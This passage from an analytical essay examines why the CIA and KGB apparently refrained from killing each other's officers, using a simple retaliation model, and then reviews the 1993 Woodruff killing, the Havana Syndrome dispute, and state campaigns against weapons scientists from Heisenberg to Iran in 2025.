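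| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Little to gain | Services kill people whose deaths are useful to them, and attack a rival officer only if he becomes valuable enough |
| Expulsion is cheaper | Officers are safe where the host country can send them home, and less safe in third countries |
| Political control | Services don't attack without approval, and restraint lasts as long as the leaders want it to |
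| Fear of a wider crisis | Each superpower avoids killing any of the other's personnel, including soldiers |
| Professional fellow feeling | Officers refuse to attack their rivals even when an attack would pay and stay secret |
| Fear of retaliation | A service holds back when it expects the rival to trace the attack, and goes ahead when it thinks it can hide its part |

### Little to gain, and an easier remedy

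The known killings closely match what the killers were likely to gain. The Soviet services murdered defectors and exiles. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, Russian leaders still want such murders to deter defection, because too many of their officers would be tempted to leave for a better life if they didn't believe that treason meant death. Killing a CIA officer would not have had that benefit.

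This explanation also allows for exceptions, which the two plans to abduct a CIA officer in Beirut appear to be. According to Ynetnews, Andropov told Brezhnev that the CIA's station chief could supply "credible information on American intelligence's plans and operations in the Middle East". But having little to gain can't explain why Andropov stopped the later plan, since the American was as valuable to the KGB after six months of preparation as before.

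A service had even less reason to hurt an officer whom its government could send home. The Los Angeles Times wrote in its 1996 editorial that countries usually deported captured spies quickly, and often quietly. Even officers without immunity could benefit from this practice. In February 1972 the FBI arrested Valery Markelov, a Soviet translator at the United Nations, for taking secret documents about a navy fighter from an engineer who was cooperating with the bureau. Two days later, on the State Department's instructions, the prosecutor asked the court to cut his bail from $500,000 to $100,000 and release him to the Soviet ambassador. Three months after the arrest, just before President Nixon's summit with Brezhnev, the government moved to quash the indictment, and Markelov went home, according to The Washington Post.

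Each government had an interest in mild penalties because each was spying on the other. In *The Liberty to Spy*, Lubin (2020) quotes the jurist Julius Stone, who wrote in the early 1960s of a "system of reciprocally tolerated espionage". Other lawyers of the time disagreed, and one called spying an illegal intervention. Lubin argues that states are at liberty to spy but that their targets have no duty to tolerate it. His view fits the treatment of officers under diplomatic cover fairly well.

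The option of expulsion didn't protect officers in third countries, because the KGB couldn't expel a CIA officer from Beirut or Vienna. If easy expulsion were the main cause of the restraint, we would expect the two services to have killed each other's officers in such cities. The KGB did choose Beirut for both of its known abduction plans. But apart from the unexplained death in Peru, no known killing in a third country looks like an attack by one service on the other's officer. Expulsion therefore explains officers' safety in Moscow and Washington much better than their safety elsewhere.

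### Who gave the orders

The KGB needed permission for actions much less serious than murder. Bukovsky Archive's *Disguised weaponry for Haddad (PFLP)* (2017) reproduces a KGB memorandum about a secret visit to Moscow by Haddad, the KGB's Palestinian ally. The memorandum cites the Communist Party Central Committee's approval, dated 14 August 1974. A service that sought the party's consent before bringing a useful contact to Moscow was unlikely to murder a CIA officer on its own initiative.

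But leaders who can forbid an attack can also approve one, as Brezhnev reportedly did in 1970. Politicians could also be less cautious than their spies, as President Carter was when he went ahead with the 1978 spy trial that the CIA opposed. Political control explains why the decision came from someone with more than one operation to think about, but it doesn't explain why that person decided against an attack.

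On the American side, the law probably restrained the CIA after the mid-1970s. Masters and Devine report that the agency has not targeted hostile intelligence officers or American traitors since the Church Committee's inquiry. The restraint toward traitors is more revealing because the KGB had hunted down Soviet defectors. If the CIA had cared only about reciprocity, it would have felt free to do the same to Americans who fled to Moscow, such as its former officer Edward Lee Howard. Killing a man under the KGB's protection would have been difficult, and the claim that the CIA spared traitors comes from a CIA veteran defending his service. But if that claim is accurate, the CIA showed more restraint than any bargain with the KGB required.

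### The danger of a wider crisis

Devine also mentions the threat of nuclear destruction. If that threat protected intelligence officers, it should also have protected Soviet soldiers, since a Soviet colonel's death could cause a crisis whichever service he belonged to.

The restraint didn't protect Soviet officers in Afghanistan. In March 1985 President Reagan signed a directive that made the defeat of Soviet troops there the aim of the CIA's secret aid. *Anatomy of a Victory* (Coll, 1992) quotes a Western official who said that the escalation "was directed at killing Russian military officers" and that it made people nervous. The CIA began to provide satellite pictures of Soviet positions, intercepted Soviet communications and plans for guerrilla operations. This help brought the CIA closer to choosing who was killed than if it had supplied only money and weapons.

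Washington was much more careful about the Soviet border. The Reagan administration refused to give Pakistan detailed satellite photographs of military targets inside the Soviet Union. Coll also reports that CIA lawyers debated whether the guerrillas could lawfully attack the Soviet end of a bridge between Afghanistan and the Soviet Union.

In April 1987, three teams equipped by Pakistani intelligence attacked an airfield, a road and a factory site in Soviet Central Asia, according to Coll's *Ghost Wars*. Moscow sent warnings to Islamabad and Washington, including a threat to Pakistan's "security and integrity", which Coll reads as a euphemism for invasion. The Americans replied that they had never approved attacks on Soviet soil. Bearden, then the CIA's station chief in Pakistan, telephoned the Pakistani officer in charge and asked him not to start a third world war, and the raids stopped.

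The fear of a wider war was therefore real, but it protected Soviet territory, not Soviet officers. The economist Thomas Schelling offered a reason for such restraint in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Enemies who can't negotiate tend to settle on conspicuous limits, such as a river or a complete ban on gas, because each side can guess that the other will stop there too. A ban on killing each other's officers would likewise have been easier to guess than a rule that allowed a few killings. Schelling's argument shows that such a ban would have been workable, but not that the CIA and the KGB had one.

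A single death was also unlikely to bring nuclear war closer. When a Soviet sentry shot Major Nicholson in 1985, the two armies' commanders met within three weeks. Andropov asked Kalugin in 1978, "Are you going to start a war?", but he went on to describe a war of kidnappings between intelligence services.

### Fellow feeling

Some officers respected their opponents, as Sellers found when the KGB arrested him. But Kalugin spent half a year arranging the abduction of a fellow professional in Beirut, and in his account of the plan he expresses no scruples about it. After the defector Artamonov died, Kalugin "felt bad for Artamonov" but worse for himself, because the KGB had lost a valuable prize.

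Kalugin's professional loyalty was to the people who had spied for him. American prosecutors later made him testify against George Trofimoff, a US Army Reserve colonel who had sold secrets to the KGB. Kalugin thought it unethical to testify against a man who had trusted him, and calls doing so perhaps the lowest point of his intelligence career.

Andropov came a little closer to stating a principle. "We shouldn't do this kind of thing," he told Kalugin on the telephone, but every reason he then gave was about what would happen if the Americans found out. There is even less sign of respect in the KGB's file on its 1970 target in Beirut, a CIA man who, according to Ynetnews, was described there as having a "pathological hostility towards the USSR". Respect between officers may have made an arrest more courteous, but there is no known case in which it stopped an attack.

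### When fear of retaliation is enough

Andropov's changing decisions about Beirut fit fear of retaliation better than any other cause.

A simple model shows when such fear should be enough to hold a service back. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any archive. Suppose that killing a rival officer brings a one-time gain, *g*. With probability *p* the rival establishes who did it, and it then imposes a loss, *L*, in every later year. A service cares less about losses that are further off, so it counts next year's loss at a fraction *d* of its full size, the following year's at *d* × *d*, and so on. These fractions add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), so restraint pays when

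*g* < *p* × *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

If the gain is 2, the yearly loss is 1 and *d* is 0.9, the endless series of later losses is equivalent to a loss of 9 today. If the rival has an even chance of tracing the killing, the right side is 4.5, which is more than the gain, so the service should hold back. If the chance is only one in ten, the right side is 0.9 and the service gains more than it loses by killing. The two sides are equal when the chance is about 22 per cent. The table keeps the gain at 2 and changes one other value at a time.

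| Situation | *p* | *L* | *d* | Right side | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long rivalry, good attribution | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Poor attribution | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| Rivalry that may soon end | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | No |
| Little for the rival to hit back at | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.35 | No |

A long rivalry matters because the threat of retaliation restrains a side only if it expects to face its rival again. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this point in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) with the trenches of the First World War, where units that faced each other for weeks often avoided shooting to kill because each knew the other could retaliate the next day. The CIA and the KGB faced each other for more than 35 years, and for most of that time neither had much reason to expect the other to disappear.

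For restraint to hold, both sides also need something to lose. Each service kept officers abroad where the other could reach them, though the number of officers doesn't measure how much a service stood to lose. According to The Washington Post, the CIA was especially worried about reprisals in 1978 because it had so few people in Moscow and was already under pressure there. The potential losses needn't be equal. If Andropov was right that the Americans were better at kidnapping, he had more to fear from an exchange of kidnappings than a CIA director did.

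Attribution is the part a service can most easily manipulate, and the KGB did so. When it armed Haddad's group, it removed Soviet markings from the weapons and included some weapons from West Germany, the United States and Britain, according to Ynetnews.

It also lied afterward. When Artamonov vanished in Vienna, President Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, asked Brezhnev what had happened, and Brezhnev replied that the Soviet Union would like to know too. The KGB later fed a Soviet journalist a false story that the CIA had killed Artamonov after discovering that he was working for Moscow. Some American officials suspected the KGB, but Kalugin says that for more than a year nobody could establish where Artamonov had gone. A government with only suspicions will find it harder to justify killing someone in return.

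### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that an innocent service suffers nothing. In practice the rival may blame it for a death it had no part in. Call the probability of that mistake *q*. Holding back then saves the service only the difference between the two risks, and the condition becomes

*g* < (*p* − *q*) × *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.3, the right side falls from 4.5 to 1.8, and restraint is no longer the better choice. A service that expects to be blamed even if it is innocent has less reason to hold back. The CIA's inquiry into Nikitenko's death was valuable partly because checks like it give a service a reason to stay innocent.

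Another assumption is that the punishment never ends. If the rival relents after three years, the right side drops to about 1.2, even with a 50% chance of attribution. The losses would have to last six years before restraint was the better choice again. Real quarrels between the services could be much shorter. The KGB arrested the American businessman Crawford in the summer of 1978 and let him fly home that September. A murder would presumably have caused a longer and more bitter quarrel, but nobody knows how long.

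It isn't certain that either side would have carried out the threat. When the Soviets suspected the CIA over their missing officers and the death in Peru, The Moscow Times reports only one response, a complaint through the secret channel. They may have taken revenge that never became public. In any case, Andropov acted on what he believed the Americans would do, and his belief could restrain him even if it was wrong.

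The model also treats each side as a single decision-maker. When Pakistan's army ordered its operations chief to recall the teams he had sent into the Soviet Union, he said he had no way to recall them because none had a radio. Moscow might have answered those raids with force while the Americans truthfully denied approving them. Galkin's arrest in 1996 was a similar case on a smaller scale. Officials blamed it on a miscommunication between the FBI and the CIA, according to the Los Angeles Times.

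Hired militants are harder still to control. Ynetnews reports that a Palestinian on the KGB's payroll commanded the 1976 operation to assassinate Francis Meloy, the American ambassador in Beirut. The murder doesn't appear in Mitrokhin's notes, and the article's suggestion that the KGB must have known about it is a guess. But if Washington had learned of the man's link with the KGB, it might well have held Moscow responsible, even if no one there had given the order.

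### Which cases can separate the two views

In most years, a service had almost nothing to gain from killing most of its rival's officers. With a gain of 0.05 in the model, restraint is the better choice even if the rival has only a one in a hundred chance of tracing the killing. If the effort and embarrassment of a murder outweigh the gain, the service will leave the officer alone even without a threat from its rival. A tacit agreement and a simple lack of motive would then both produce a year without killings.

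Many years without a killing are only weak evidence of an agreement. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a year without a killing was 99 per cent likely if the services had an agreement and 98 per cent likely if they merely had little to gain from killing. Forty such years would raise the odds in favour of an agreement by a factor of only about 1.5. Someone who first thought an agreement half as likely as the alternative would now think it about three-quarters as likely.

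The Beirut plans are more informative because the expected gain was high. If CIA officers had been safe only because the KGB had nothing to gain by targeting them, Andropov would have had no reason to stop Kalugin. But Andropov's earlier signature, like Brezhnev's approval in 1970, is evidence against a firm agreement. The KGB's leaders weighed the gain against the chance of exposure and reached different decisions in 1970 and 1978.

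Fear of retaliation therefore best explains the one known occasion when the KGB had a strong motive and still drew back. Having little to gain better explains the many years when, as far as anyone knows, neither service tried to kill the other's officers. But the Beirut evidence bears more directly on kidnapping than on murder, and it shows only the KGB's restraint, while a shared limit would also require the CIA's.

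Other rejected proposals in either service's files could help explain the restraint, especially plans for attacks that planners expected to bring a large gain and thought nobody would trace. Fear of retaliation gives a service little reason to refuse such a plan, so a refusal would point to law, scruple or a rule that its leaders took seriously. The 1970 plan is the only known proposal that comes close to this description, and Brezhnev approved it, if the account drawn from Mitrokhin's notes is right.

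## Whether the restraint survived the Cold War

If fear of retaliation in a long contest had protected CIA officers, that protection should have weakened after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, when neither side knew whether the contest would continue. But Russia's services also had less reason to attack Americans then. Less than two years after the breakup, someone shot and killed a CIA officer in the former Soviet republic of Georgia.

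### Freddie Woodruff, Georgia, 1993

Woodruff was officially a regional-affairs officer at the new American embassy in Tbilisi, but according to Time's *A Casualty of Chaos*, he was the CIA's acting station chief. On 8 August 1993 he went sightseeing in the mountains with two Georgian women and Eldar Gogoladze, the security chief of Georgia's leader, Eduard Shevardnadze. Gogoladze was driving them home when a single rifle bullet hit Woodruff in the head. James Woolsey, the CIA's director, flew in to collect the body.

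Georgian investigators soon said that Anzor Sharmaidze, a young soldier, had confessed to firing at the back of the car because it didn't stop to pick him up, as The Independent reported that month. A court convicted him early in 1994 and sentenced him to 15 years' hard labour. Washington accepted the Georgian finding that the attack was random and not political, according to The Moscow Times' *Agent Shooting 'Random'*. The finding wasn't absurd, because criminals were known to prey on people along that stretch of road.

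The case against Sharmaidze looks poor, however. He withdrew his confession and said he had made it under torture, according to The Spokesman-Review (1996). Witnesses later said that they, too, had been tortured into identifying him. The physical evidence also seems hard to reconcile with a shot from behind the car. The autopsy put the wound at the front of the head, and there was no sign of a bullet hole in the rear window, according to a Washington Times (2018) review of a book on the case by Michael Pullara, a lawyer for Woodruff's family.

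The same review says a new trial freed Sharmaidze. But Vice's *The Quest to Pin the 90s Murder of a CIA Agent* reports that he left prison in 2008 and that no court ever formally overturned his conviction. In 2013 Georgia's justice minister wanted to investigate the killing again. News Sniffer's *New Look at a C.I.A. Officer’s Death* reports that Pullara called Sharmaidze the victim of a "cruel compromise" because his conviction gave Washington a culprit and kept Russia out of the matter.

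Sharmaidze's innocence would not prove Moscow's guilt. The most direct accusation came in 1996 from Shota Kviraya, Georgia's security minister, who said that his predecessor, Igor Giorgadze, had arranged the murder on Russian orders. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, called this "groundless", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Accused of Slaying American* (1996). Kviraya also accused Gogoladze of taking part. The Georgian government had already charged Giorgadze over a car bomb attack on Shevardnadze and believed Giorgadze was hiding in Moscow, so it had a reason to add to the charges against him.

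Other theories offer a motive but little evidence. One is that the GRU, Russian military intelligence, killed Woodruff because he was telling Shevardnadze about Russian military support for Georgian separatists. Another involves Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who was spying for Moscow. Ames visited Tbilisi in July 1993, and after his arrest the following February people asked whether Woodruff had happened to discover his spying, as Deseret News reported.

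If the Ames theory is true, Woodruff was killed when he was about to expose a valuable spy, and the Cold War record has no such test of the restraint. But the only evidence for the theory is the timing of Ames's visit. In his book, Pullara accuses a former KGB man, but no court has tested the accusation. The Daily Beast's *Who Blew Out a CIA Spy’s Brains?* reports that the man says he was Woodruff's best friend. The killing remains unsolved, and a Russian role is possible but unproven.

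Pullara's "compromise" would matter even if Russia had nothing to do with the murder. A threat to retaliate works only if the victim's government wants to know who was responsible. In 1993 the United States was trying to establish itself in Georgia without a quarrel with Moscow, so it was convenient to blame a lone soldier. If Russian officers concluded that Washington would sometimes prefer not to know who was behind an attack, they had less reason to fear retaliation than the CIA's ability to trace one would suggest.

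### The illnesses that began in Havana

The second possible breach involves injuries, not deaths. In December 2016 a CIA officer under diplomatic cover in Havana told medical staff that he had felt pressure and heard a strange sound at home, followed by headaches and dizziness. Cuban intelligence often harassed American officers but had never hurt them physically. By February 2017 nearly every officer in the small CIA station had reported something similar, according to *Havana Syndrome* (2021), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. American officials in Guangzhou, China, reported the same kind of illness in 2018, and reports from around the world followed. The US government calls these cases "anomalous health incidents".

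Adam Entous, a journalist who investigated the Havana cases, said at a Belfer Center discussion that the number of reports jumped after the American ambassador described the problem to all his staff. People who had kept quiet may have realised that they weren't alone, or some staff may have begun to interpret ordinary headaches as attacks.

Marc Polymeropoulos's case is the most relevant to any rule between the services. He was a senior CIA operations officer, and the agency had moved him from the Middle East to help push back against Russia. In December 2017 he went to Moscow, partly for official meetings with the Russian security services. The Russians had tried to deny him a visa, and they followed him constantly but didn't harass him. One night, in a hotel near the embassy, he woke with violent vertigo, a blinding headache and ringing in his ears, which he thought might be food poisoning.

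The symptoms came back days later and never fully went away. He retired in 2019. After he went public in 2020, the CIA sent him to Walter Reed military hospital, where doctors diagnosed a traumatic brain injury. If a Russian service caused the injury, it attacked a serving officer who had come to talk to it. But the diagnosis can't establish the cause, and no one has publicly identified an attacker.

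A proven Russian attack would break Jack Devine's broader version of the rule, which barred any physical attack, but not the narrow version, which covers only killing.

### What the US government has concluded

American officials have reached different conclusions, partly because the scientific panels asked what could cause such symptoms, while the intelligence agencies asked whether a foreign government had caused them.

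| Date | Body | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine | Pulsed radio-frequency energy was the most plausible cause of some cases |
| January 2022 | CIA, interim finding | No sustained worldwide campaign by a hostile power; about two dozen cases unexplained |
| 2022 | Expert panel for the intelligence agencies | Pulsed electromagnetic energy from outside could plausibly explain some cases |
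| March 2023 | US intelligence agencies | Foreign responsibility "very unlikely" |
| January 2025 | US intelligence agencies | Still very unlikely overall, but not ruled out in a few cases |
| June 2026 | Director of National Intelligence | Withdrew the 2023 and 2025 assessments |

The 2025 assessment hid some disagreement. According to The Insider's *The biggest cover-up of my adult life*, two agencies changed their minds in 2024. One thought there was a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had developed a weapon of this kind, and the other gave the same odds that someone had already used one.

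Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, withdrew both assessments shortly before she was due to leave office. Her office said they had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed other analyses and relied on an ethically flawed medical study (Lillis, 2026, *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*, CNN). The withdrawal doesn't establish the opposite conclusion, and her office did not announce that Russia was responsible.

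The government's other actions are also ambiguous. In July 2026 the Pentagon said that it had paid nearly $3 million to people affected and renamed its investigating team the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team, according to *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026). The new name suggests that the Pentagon suspects directed energy. But the payments prove little, because officials had already supported compensation while saying that they didn't know the cause.

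### The case against GRU Unit 29155

*The Insider*, *Der Spiegel* and the CBS programme *60 Minutes* blame the GRU's Unit 29155, which investigators have tied to poisonings and bombings in Europe. In 2024 they published evidence on two cases, in Frankfurt in 2014 and Tbilisi in 2021.

The Tbilisi victim was a nurse whose husband worked at the American embassy for the Justice Department. She felt a piercing sound in her ear while doing laundry, went outside and saw a tall man by a black Mercedes, which she photographed as it drove away. Years later journalists showed her a picture of Albert Averyanov, son of the unit's founding commander, and she identified him as the man she had seen, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Havana Syndrome* (2024). Former CIA officers told The Insider that the agency's Tbilisi station later found evidence that he had travelled to Georgia around the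 time of the incident.

A witness can easily be wrong about a stranger she saw briefly years before, but the travel evidence makes this identification more credible. The evidence still doesn't show what he was doing there. The Insider argues that the unit's presence is incriminating because it carries out attacks rather than ordinary spying. But the unit also has to travel to prepare other operations, and some of its trips will coincide with reported illnesses by chance.

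How often that would happen depends on how much the unit travels. Suppose some of its men are in a given city on one day in fifty. Chance alone would then produce about 30 matches among the roughly 1,500 reports, and two among 100 of the most serious cases. Christo Grozev, an investigative journalist who works with The Insider, has found further matches, including a possible technical team in Cuba when the Havana cases began, according to Martí Noticias' *Nuevo libro sigue el rastro de Rusia en La Habana*. To judge those matches, we would also need to know how often the unit visited places where nobody fell ill.

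The investigators have a stronger answer to the objection that no such weapon could exist. CBS News' *Former CIA officer criticizes the agency's investigation into Havana Syndrome* reports that undercover American agents bought a microwave device from a Russian criminal network in 2024. It was small enough for one person to carry, whereas some CIA officials believed that such a weapon would have to be as big as a truck. The programme's sources said that vital components came from Russia and that tests on rats and sheep had produced injuries like those in the human cases, but that nobody had linked the device to a particular attack. They also described security videos of Americans suddenly clutching their heads or collapsing, but the reporters hadn't seen the footage.

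If the tests are as described, a portable weapon is feasible, but this doesn't show that Russia used one on Americans. Sceptics can also point to Scientific American's *Soviet-Era Pseudoscience Lurks behind ‘Havana Syndrome’ Worries*, which describes how Americans have long believed in Russian brain weapons based on bad studies.

### The dispute inside the CIA

A former CIA officer whom The Insider calls John Thorne worked in the agency's unit on the illnesses and says its leaders assumed from the start that the causes were environmental or psychological. He says that stations abroad had instructions not to investigate, and that his superiors dismissed corroborating evidence as circumstantial when it arrived. He also describes a colleague mocking the victims by pretending to be electrocuted. Thorne estimates that headquarters was split about evenly over whether the attacks were real.

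Another former official, a senior analyst, gave The Insider a different account. He said the agencies had lacked evidence that a state was behind most of the cases, not that they had ruled it out in every case. He also said nobody wanted to be the analyst who cleared Russia. A former head of analysis called the inquiry one of the most thorough in a 37-year career.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Thorne accepts that fear explains many of the 1,500 reports, and the analyst accepts that a few may have been attacks. If Russia targeted only a couple of dozen officers, a finding that most cases weren't attacks would be correct but would miss the ones that were. The agency's paramilitary staff reasoned that they themselves couldn't have attacked 1,500 people without being caught, which is a good argument against a vast campaign but doesn't apply to a small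 one.

Michael Rey and Oriana Zill de Granados, *60 Minutes* producers who have followed the story for years, published a book in October 2026 that blames Russia for at least some Havana Syndrome cases. The New York Times' review, *The mystery of the 'Havana Syndrome'* (2026), calls theirs the strongest case yet. They concede that they lack irrefutable proof. They were still arguing their case in December 2026, in an interview carried by WXXI News, *'The Havana Syndrome' authors detail mysterious attacks on U.S. diplomats and spies* (2026). Nobody has publicly proved that a weapon caused any particular case or that a Russian officer used one.

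If the accusation is right, fear of retaliation may have changed the form of violence without stopping it. An injury with no visible signs can end an officer's career without giving his government a murder to avenge or a certain culprit. According to the Belfer Center's report, Pentagon officials in the first Trump administration discussed tougher measures against GRU officers, but many were wary of acting without a high-confidence assessment.

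### Burns's warning in Moscow

In Moscow in November 2021, William Burns, the CIA's director, raised the illnesses with the leaders of the SVR and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. He told them, without accusing them, that such attacks would be out of bounds for a "professional intelligence service" and that Russia would face "consequences" if it was behind them, according to The Washington Times (2021), citing The Washington Post. The Russians reportedly denied knowing anything about it.

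Burns had joined the CIA that year expecting to find that Russia was responsible, but Lillis reports that he gradually changed his mind as his analysts failed to find proof. His warning matters even if Russia had nothing to do with the illnesses, because he stated a limit directly to the people he expected to keep it and told them that breaking it would have consequences. He also appealed to a standard of professional conduct, which would have made little sense if he thought the Russians recognised no such standard.

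The CIA gave the KGB a similar warning in 1976 about Richard Welch's murder the previous December, but it is known only from one anonymous recollection published decades later. Burns's warning became public within weeks, and The New York Times confirmed it with people briefed on the talks (Regenstein 2024, *Havana Syndrome*). President Biden had already raised the subject with Vladimir Putin that summer.

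What the Russians thought of the limit is less clear. As far as anyone has reported, they denied the attacks and did not argue that such attacks would be fair. A government might do that because it accepted the limit or because it wanted to avoid blame. Moscow had responded in much the same way during the Cold War, when the Americans complained for years about microwaves the Soviets were beaming at the American embassy. In 1975 Brezhnev assured President Ford that the radiation was industrial and well below American safety limits. The beams probably had to do with bugging or jamming equipment, so any harm may have been a side effect. The same could be true of some later cases, if a device was responsible at all.

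The warning reportedly went to the SVR and the FSB, but journalists accuse a third Russian service, the GRU. The warning would restrain the GRU only if someone above the services passed it on and enforced it.

Regenstein suggests that Burns's threats may have ended the attacks. He describes an apparent second warning, given to the SVR's chief in Ankara in November 2022, and says that nobody had publicly reported an attack since. But reports could also have dwindled because the publicity faded, or because the intelligence agencies had told their staff that an enemy was probably not to blame. The reports may not have stopped, either. Blick's *Mysteriöses Havanna-Syndrom* relays a claim by the American journalist Catherine Herridge that Walter Reed had treated at least six new cases since the summer of 2026, though the hospital had not confirmed it.

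### Services at war

Russia's war against Ukraine is a harsher test of whether intelligence officers spare each other, though it does not test any agreement with the CIA. Since the full-scale invasion of February 2022, serving intelligence officers on both sides have died in targeted attacks. Some of the oldest of these officers began their careers in the KGB, whose Ukrainian branch became Ukraine's security service, the SBU. If professional fellow feeling could protect officers from each other, it should have protected these.

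War also removes most of the other reasons for restraint. The two countries have no embassies in each other's capitals, so they can't expel spies who work there. Their leaders have already accepted the wider conflict they might otherwise have feared. Killing an officer who runs sabotage or finds targets can also bring an immediate military gain.

The threat of retaliation also deters much less, because the enemy is attacking anyway. In the model of restraint, *p* was the chance of punishment after a killing and *q* the chance of the same punishment without one. Suppose that *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.9, with the yearly loss still 1 and *d* still 0.9. Holding back then saves a service only 0.05 × 9, or 0.45, which is far less than a gain of 2 from a killing. To hold back, each side would need some reason to believe that its restraint would make the other stop.

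War removes many restraints at once, so these killings don't show which restraint mattered most in peacetime. They do count against the idea that intelligence officers follow a general professional rule whatever their governments are doing. The CIA and the KGB never had to maintain their restraint through a direct war between their countries, so their record doesn't show that it would have survived one.

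The CIA has some involvement in this war. Its operations directorate spent a decade training Ukrainian paramilitaries and intelligence officers, according to The Insider. That raises the same question of responsibility as the weapons the CIA sent to Afghanistan, and Moscow may blame the agency for deaths it did not order. So far, no Russian service is publicly known to have killed a CIA officer in return.

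## When states have killed the scientists of a rival's weapons programme

Weapons scientists are a closer comparison for AI researchers than embassy officers are. Most are civilians without diplomatic immunity, and a rival state may fear what they are building. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, by two political scientists, counts nearly 100 cases between 1944 and June 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to keep an enemy from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, but Britain and the Soviet Union also carried out some. Since 1950, the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

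In the autumn of 1942 two émigré physicists, Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe, suggested kidnapping Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, in case he was building an atomic bomb for Hitler. The idea grew into an American plan to kill him. In December 1944 US intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave any sign that Germany was close to a bomb. Heisenberg gave no such sign, and Berg left him unharmed.

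In *Overview: nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (2020), an update of a 2012 article, Tobey uses the Heisenberg episode to show how badly a state can misjudge a scientist's importance. Several of the Americans' physicists had studied with Heisenberg, but they tended to overrate his role in the German programme. Bethe said in 1993 that by 1944 the idea of kidnapping him made no sense.

### German rocket engineers in Egypt, 1962–63

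In July 1962 Egypt test-fired a rocket that West German engineers, many of whom had worked on Nazi Germany's rockets, had helped to build. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, began a campaign against the engineers called Operation Damocles. Heinz Krug, who ran a Munich company that supplied the project, disappeared that September. Tobey reports that the Mossad assassinated him, though accounts of how he died differ. In November a parcel bomb injured the secretary of Wolfgang Pilz, a rocket scientist in Cairo, and another killed five Egyptian workers at the rocket factory. The following February an attempt to kill Hans Kleinwachter, an electronics expert, failed when the weapon malfunctioned.

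The Mossad also threatened the engineers' families. The Swiss authorities arrested two of its men, an Israeli and an Austrian, for telling Heidi Goercke that her father would be in danger unless he came home from Egypt. Israel denied the violence and said its people used only "peaceful persuasion". But the arrests caused a scandal while Israeli diplomats were trying to build relations with West Germany. In March 1963 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion stopped the attacks and forced out the Mossad's chief, Isser Harel. The campaign ended because it was harming Israel's diplomacy, not because anyone had killed Israelis in return.

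By the end of 1963 the German scientists had left Egypt, and by 1967 its rocket programme was at a standstill. Few such campaigns have had a clearer result, but the circumstances were unusual. The Germans were hired foreigners who could give up their contracts and go home, and they were also under diplomatic pressure to leave. Egypt eventually got rockets from the Soviet Union instead. Harel's successor thought Harel had exaggerated the danger from the start.

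Later attacks were harder to trace. In 1980 someone beat Yahia El-Meshad, the head of Iraq's nuclear programme, to death in a Paris hotel room. In 1990 a gunman killed Gerald Bull outside his flat in Brussels. Bull was a Canadian artillery engineer who had reportedly advised both Iran and Iraq.

### Iranian scientists, 2010–2020

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists in Tehran: Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan. Bombs killed three of them, and gunmen on motorcycles shot Rezaeinejad outside his home. A fifth man, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb on the day that Shahriari died. Some lists add Ardeshir Hosseinpour, who died in 2007, but his death may have been an accident.

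Iran blamed Israel, the United States and Britain for the killings. The United States denied any part in them, and Western intelligence sources attributed them to the Mossad. Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, called the killings a crime against humanity but said that Iran "is not going to retaliate". Tobey took this partly as a reminder that Iran could retaliate. The killings reportedly stopped in 2013 because the United States, which was negotiating limits on Iran's programme, wanted them to stop.

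Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was a more senior target. He had founded SPND, an Iranian defence research organisation that Israel and Western governments had long accused of gathering the knowledge needed for a bomb. On 27 November 2020 his killers shot him in his car with a remotely operated machine gun they had smuggled into Iran. Many people blamed Israel. The defence analyst Dino Garner argues in *We'll Go No More Enriching*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, that Fakhrizadeh's death differed in kind from the earlier ones because he understood how every part of the programme fitted together. But according to an editor's note on Tobey's article, The Washington Post reported at the time that the killing would have little effect on Iran's existing nuclear programme.

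### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders. That night it also killed nine senior nuclear scientists in their homes in an operation called Narnia. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* reports that Israeli intelligence had chosen its targets by November 2024 and struck them at the same time so that none could warn the others. Earlier attacks had taken place on the road, so the scientists apparently thought they were safe at home. Abbasi, who had survived the 2010 bombing, was among the dead.

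Israel claimed responsibility for these killings at once. On 24 June, in one of its last strikes before a ceasefire, it killed Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, an explosives specialist. An attack on a relative's house on 13 June had missed him but killed his 17-year-old son. Israel's ambassador to France then said at least 14 scientists had been killed, according to Avaz's *Izraelci su ubili najmanje 14 naučnika iz iranskog nuklearnog programa*, a Bosnian report that relays the Associated Press. Later counts range from about 20 to more than 30, perhaps because sources define "nuclear scientist" differently.

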